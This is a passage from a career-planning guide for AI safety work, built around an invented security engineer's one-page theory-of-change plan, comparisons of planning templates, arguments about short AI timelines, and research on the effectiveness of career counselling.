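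A first answer can be wrong and still help with choosing next steps. In *Theory of change as a hypothesis*, Bye (2020) imagines a first-year student who wants to work on climate change and writes down two routes, one through a job in Congress and one through a solar company. Neither is likely to happen as written, but the student now has reasons to take a policy class, spend a day with a congressional staffer and intern at a solar company, because each would help show which route to drop.

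### The engineer's one-page plan

The security engineer can now combine her argument with parts of several templates. Her weakest link is whether executives would act on a bad test result, so she looks into that first. The plan below is an invented example, dated 1 February.

| Part of the plan | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Theory of change | My hacking tests reveal a danger that other testers would miss. Executives see the result and limit access to the model until grid operators have repaired the flaws it can exploit. |
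| Weakest link | Executives may not act. I guessed a 0.4 chance, but it could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.6. |
| Cheap test, by 14 February | Read the safety reports on ten recent models. Ask three people who have worked on evaluation teams what happened the last time a test had a worrying result. |
| 30-day action, by 3 March | Build one hacking test on a small copy of a company network, with no internet connection. Send it to two evaluation researchers for criticism. |
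| Six-month aim, by 1 August | Have one test that another team uses, and have applied to five evaluation teams. |
| Plan A | Join a company's evaluation team, preferably where executives have said in advance which results would trigger which safeguards. |
| Plan B | If nobody hires me, publish a tool that keeps AI agents inside their test environments. If companies ignore test results, help repair grid software instead. |
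| Plan Z | Stay in bank security and save six months' expenses. |
| What would change the plan | If I find five worrying results and no company acted on any of them, I drop Plan A. |

She does the short test before the 30-day action because it takes only about two weekends. The 80,000 Hours template also recommends starting with the ways of getting information that take the least time and effort. Building a test then shows her whether she is good at the work and likes it. BlueDot Impact's technical course includes a guide for software engineers on making a first contribution to AI safety in less than a week, so a month is generous for someone with her experience.

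She has two versions of Plan B because Plan A could fail for two reasons. If nobody hires her, she can still do related work from outside. If companies ignore their own evaluation teams, moving to another company's team would probably fail for the same reason, so she needs work that doesn't rely on executives taking her advice. Without a causal chain, she might have written "apply to a different AI company" as her backup without noticing this problem.

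The last row needs a number, or she will be tempted to explain away whatever she finds. By her earlier guesses, if she got the job, her chance of reducing harm would be 0.06 times the chance that the company acts. The containment tool has a 0.005 chance of reducing harm, so it is the better choice if the company's chance of acting is below about 0.08, or 1 in 12.

Five ignored warnings would be fairly strong evidence that the chance is as low as 8%. She would find five in a row only about 8% of the time if companies act on 40% of serious results, but about 66% of the time if they act on 8%. This calculation assumes that the cases are independent, which they would not be if all five came from one company with the same chief executive. Her sample may also be skewed, since companies choose what to publish and the former employees willing to talk may be those who left unhappy. She should look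 for cases at several companies and ask each person for an example where a result did change something.

### Which template to use

*Finding Your Leverage Point* is the best choice for someone who already follows AI governance and has one free evening, because its questions make the reader decide and it ends with criticism from other people. A newcomer who can't yet describe a threat model would do better to take the *AGI Strategy* course, which has deadlines and a group to argue with.

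The *Personal Theory of Impact* project suits people like the engineer, who have an argument and some relevant skills but have never talked to anyone doing the work. They need to set aside the 20 hours, because most of the benefit comes from the conversations and trials.

The 80,000 Hours template is better for people with dependants or little savings, because it makes them plan for failure. It is also better for people who aren't sure AI is the problem they should work on. People comparing several problems from scratch may want the longer workbook. For someone who only has to choose between two job offers, 80,000 Hours recommends its separate decision process as the quicker option.

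People who already work in AI safety can start from their current work instead. *Theory of Change* suggests they list their goals for the month and any task that takes more than ten hours a week, and keep asking what each one is for until they reach something they care about for its own sake. They then work backwards from that to see whether something else would achieve it sooner.

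## When career planning gets in the way, and how often to revise

The engineer's plan runs to 1 August, and much of it could be wrong by then. A company might drop the safeguards it promised, a regulator might start requiring her kind of test, or she might find that she dislikes the work. Some of the strongest doubts about planning come from professional career advisers.

### Plans go out of date

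80,000 Hours says many people it has advised would never have predicted the jobs they ended up in. It warns that long-term planning "can even be counterproductive", because people become fixated on one path and fail to change course. Once the engineer has told her family and her manager that she is moving to an AI company, she has a reason to ignore bad news about that move.

People benefit from what they learn while planning, even if the plan never happens. The usual alternative is to "keep your options open", which often means taking a prestigious job in something like consulting and putting off career planning. People who do this tend to gain middling, general skills when they could have moved faster towards something better. Someone who is extremely uncertain can skip the long-term vision and choose a series of good next steps.

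A theory of change also gives the writer hypotheses to test, as it did for the first-year student who wanted to work on climate change. Without one, the student would probably join the university's climate club, then apply to the same campaign groups as a dozen people with nearly identical CVs. If the student started with a rough guess that cheap solar panels matter, they might write a blog explaining new solar technology to homeowners, which would mean interviewing local firms and perhaps helping a neighbour install panels. By graduation the student would know a lot about the industry.

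Newcomers to a field often have to guess which next step is most valuable, because someone more experienced is probably already taking any obvious one. A well-known need can still go unmet if the work is dull or badly paid, but the guesswork is a good reason to hold two or three hypotheses loosely. They protect against fixation only if some result would count against them, which is why the engineer wrote down that five ignored warnings would end her Plan A.

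### Skills may matter more than the destination

People can also spend too long choosing a career goal when they should be getting good at something. A 2021 approach starts with aptitudes, which are skills someone can build in many jobs and later use on many problems. Examples include running organisations, working inside a government, explaining ideas to a particular audience, and information security.

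Whether an AI safety team has a vacancy this year is partly luck, so an applicant may learn little from a rejection. Progress in an aptitude is easier to see. The engineer can check whether the bank promotes her and whether her closest colleagues would recommend her warmly. Someone suited to independent research on these topics should see clear signs of it after about a year of full-time effort.

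On this view, how good someone is at their work usually matters more than what kind of work it is. A person who excels in an ordinary job, and is truly ready to leave when the right opening comes, may do more in the long run than someone struggling to keep a job that looks more important. Being ready to leave is difficult because changing jobs late in a career can mean less pay and status.

One reader decided, six months after reading this advice, that it had probably been bad for their plans. It had led them to think they could carry on as normal while focusing slightly more on a few skills. They suggested being suspicious of any career advice that leads you to do roughly what you were going to do anyway. They also admitted that, under their new approach, they were doing too little to develop their skills.

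Another reader questioned the emphasis on conventional success. They estimated that, among people they knew who wanted to improve the long-run future, more than 60% of those with PhDs from top universities and more than 80% of those with medical degrees regretted finishing them. The estimate covers only one person's acquaintances, and regret is a poor measure of impact. The reply was that promotions and strong references are early signs of fit, but an advanced degree is usually worth getting only for a path that requires it.

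The two approaches overlap a good deal. In the 80,000 Hours guide, the role someone aims for is often a skill set, such as "organisation builder" or "communicator", and readers who can't choose a path may build widely useful skills instead. The two approaches differ mainly in how much weight they give to personal fit compared with the problem a job addresses.

The engineer already has a useful aptitude, and a bank is a reasonable place to improve it. That could justify another year there, but she needs her theory of change to decide when to leave. If she is following a plan rather than carrying on as normal, she should be able to name an opening that would make her resign and something she will be able to do by December that she can't do now.

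### Courses and plans can replace action

In *We do not live by course alone*, Joe Rogero describes people who have read a book on AI risk, finished two courses, and now wonder whether to take ARENA, a technical training programme, or apply to MATS, a research fellowship. Rogero, a writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, helps to run BlueDot's courses, so he sees the habit he is criticising first-hand.

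He thinks people who would suit MATS should apply, but it has far more promising applicants than it can take, and they can do something useful in the meantime. He suggests choosing a narrow topic, setting a deadline a few weeks away, and making something. His example is a short memo on how civil society groups could use publicly available information to help enforce the EU's AI Act, which took about a month of part-time work. But the memo was the final project for an AI safety course, so it supports taking courses that end in a piece of work more than it supports skipping courses.

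A reader, Mahdi, who had worked in technology for 22 years, replied that this advice assumes people have time and money to spare. Mahdi also argued that a few organisations control the funding and decide whose work counts, so they will probably dismiss an outsider's project. Rogero agreed that working this way takes spare time, savings and luck, and that people who are only just getting by shouldn't force themselves to do it. He said he had seen many people change things through work they did on their own time, but he didn't name any.

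How long the memo takes to finish depends on how much free time the writer has. If it took 40 hours, someone with ten free hours a week could finish it in four weeks, while a parent with two would need 20.

Mahdi's point about gatekeepers is also a reason to plan a little before building anything. The engineer can email her two evaluation researchers and ask what kind of hacking test they would use. If neither replies, she has learned something before spending a month on it. She doesn't need a polished theory of change at that stage, since some understanding comes only from doing the work. Even the researcher who complained about fellows without threat models accepted this.

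### AI may move too fast for a career plan

Most career advice assumes that the world people train for will still exist when they finish. Peter Wildeford, who works on export controls for AI chips, challenged this assumption for policy careers in 2026. He thinks the next one to four years will be critical, and sees about a 10% chance that AI could fully automate AI research within a year. Jack Clark of Anthropic has put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at 60%.

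On this account, someone in an ordinary career might earn about two points of impact a year for 30 years. In the years before superintelligence, most of a person's impact may instead come in a few short windows that nobody can predict. This would be like March 2020, when governments suddenly needed people who understood pandemics. Some of those who mattered most had spent years writing pandemic plans, while others had no special preparation but were well placed and reacted quickly.

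The resulting advice is to do useful policy work now, stay close to where policy windows may open, run many small experiments, and plan only a few months ahead. Past failures matter less, because officials who ignored an idea in March may want it by August. Wildeford has seen people go from knowing very little about policy to being a leading expert in some niche within 12 months, and suggests studying what they did week by week. Studying these cases can show what is possible, but not how many people tried the same thing and failed.

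He also thinks that, on these assumptions, spending six years on a PhD before doing anything useful seems insane. Whether he is right depends on more than how soon AI arrives. Suppose a PhD student achieves nothing for six years and then earns four points a year, twice the ordinary rate. The table compares the PhD with starting work now, both if all 30 years count and if only the next four do.

| Choice | All 30 years count | Only the next 4 count | Average, if equally likely |
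|---|---|---|---|
| Start work now | 60 | 8 | 34 |
| Take a six-year PhD first | 96 | 0 | 48 |

The PhD still has the higher expected impact, even with a 50% chance that it finishes too late. That reverses only if each of the four years is worth more than 4.5 ordinary years in the short-timeline world. These numbers are invented, and few PhDs double anyone's impact, but the example shows that the argument depends heavily on the coming years being unusually valuable for the person concerned.

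How much weight to give short AI timelines varies a lot between people. A senior government official may have great influence over the next two years, so they have a strong reason to act as if time is short. A new graduate has less influence now and can reasonably put more weight on slower scenarios, including one in which AI progress stalls for decades. 80,000 Hours normally expects people to build skills before their mid-thirties, but says that those with a very short time horizon could start using the skills they have sooner.

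Willingness to drop everything in a crisis may not be enough either. Many of the best openings will probably go to people who are already senior in AI companies or governments, can run large projects, or have spent years working with large models. Short timelines therefore favour skills someone can build in months. The engineer could ask an evaluation team what she should do in the next three months to become its best candidate.

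### Do written plans help?

Researchers have tested career counselling for decades and usually report an effect size, which is the difference between the average scores of people who received help and people who didn't, divided by the spread of the scores. Whiston, Rossier and Hernandez Barón, in *Evidence Based Practice in Career and Workforce Development Interventions*, reviewed three meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of earlier ones. The effects were between 0.30 and 0.48 once the analysts gave larger studies more weight. The largest of the three found an effect of 0.34, which would move an average person to about the 63rd percentile of those who had no help.

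That analysis, by Brown and Ryan Krane, pooled 62 studies with 7,725 participants. It also identified five ingredients that made help with career choices more effective: written exercises, individual feedback, information about the world of work, examples of other people's success, and building support among friends and family. Programmes with none of these had an effect of 0.22, compared with 0.45 for one ingredient, 0.61 for two and 0.99 for three. A later check found no such pattern for random combinations of other ingredients.

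This is encouraging for anyone who writes a plan and then shows it to people in the field, because doing so combines at least three of the five ingredients. But the finding comes from comparing different programmes, and those with more ingredients may also have had better staff or keener participants. A 2017 study only partly replicated it, according to *What is best practice in careers education?*, an evidence summary from CDAA, an Australian professional body. *Career construction theory*, another review, cites a second meta-analysis that picked out counsellor support, clarifying one's values and teaching about the process, but not written exercises.

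The evidence is less favourable for people who plan alone. Whiston and colleagues report that help without a counsellor was significantly less effective than every other kind. Filling in a template without showing it to anyone is close to that.

Sun and Yang (2026) isolated the effect of writing in *Effects of a future work self writing intervention on ruminative career exploration*, an experiment that randomly divided 486 final-year students at four Chinese universities into three groups. One group wrote for about 20 minutes a week, for four weeks, about the person they hoped to become at work. They described a working day, their abilities and relationships, and one step toward that future. The second group wrote about their future plans in general, and the third was a waiting-list group.

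Compared with the waiting group, the first group spent less time going over the same career doubts without reaching a decision (an effect of 0.41) and became readier to decide (0.43). They also did better than the general planners on both measures. But they didn't gather and weigh information about careers any more than the others did, and they had no clear advantage in employment. The result favours concrete writing over vague planning, but it also suggests that writing can calm people down without leading them to investigate more.

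Better evidence on employment comes from JOBS, a five-session group programme for unemployed people in the United States. It builds participants' confidence in looking for work and prepares them for setbacks. In a randomised trial, participants later earned more than the control group, and more of them were back in work at a two-year follow-up. A Plan B is also partly meant to prepare someone for rejection, though JOBS participants learned this in groups with two trained leaders.

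None of these studies compared people who wrote a personal theory of change with people who didn't, or measured whether anyone chose work that did more good. A course provider could test this by randomly assigning half its participants to write a theory of change and the other half to spend the same amount of time on conversations and small projects. A year later, judges who didn't know the group assignments could assess what each person was working on.

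### When to stop planning, and when to revise

The difference between exploring and going round in circles also helps to identify too much planning. The engineer is planning too much if she rewrites her one-page plan without having learned anything since the last version, or changes the 0.4 to 0.35 without talking to anyone who has worked on an evaluation team. It is also a bad sign if she can describe ten career paths but nobody outside the bank has seen anything she has made. Before spending another evening on the plan, she should ask which answer would change what she does next week.

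Someone is planning too little if the jobs they apply for have nothing in common except the word "AI", or if they can't say what result would make them stop. If their next step would be the same under any threat model, they probably didn't use their threat model to choose it.

80,000 Hours recommends reviewing a career plan every 6 to 24 months, or when important information is due. A researcher might decide in advance to reconsider academia if they haven't published a certain number of papers by a certain date. The main question at a review is what the person has learned since the last plan. If they've learned nothing important, they can probably carry on. Wildeford prefers to plan a few months at a time and has published a template for quarterly reviews.

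For work on AI, 24 months is too long, but constant revision makes projects harder to finish. Suppose the engineer starts a six-month project and has a 20% chance of abandoning it at each review. Her chance of finishing is 80% with one review halfway through, but 33% with a review at the end of each of the first five months. Quitting is sometimes right, but if she keeps quitting because something newer looks exciting, she will never find out whether any of her ideas worked.

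A sensible rule is to revise the plan as soon as evidence changes a link in the chain, and otherwise to wait for a fixed date. The engineer could spend an hour on the plan every three months and rewrite it from scratch every six months. How much she changes should depend on what has failed. After a rejection, she only needs another way to reach the same people, but if she stops believing that criminals could use an AI agent to shut down a power grid, she has to start again from the threat model.

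If she learns in May that a company has delayed a release because of its own team's hacking test, she should raise her estimate that week and apply there. If the only news that month is that a rival has launched a more capable model, she can finish her test and look at the plan again in August, even if everyone she follows online is talking about the launch.
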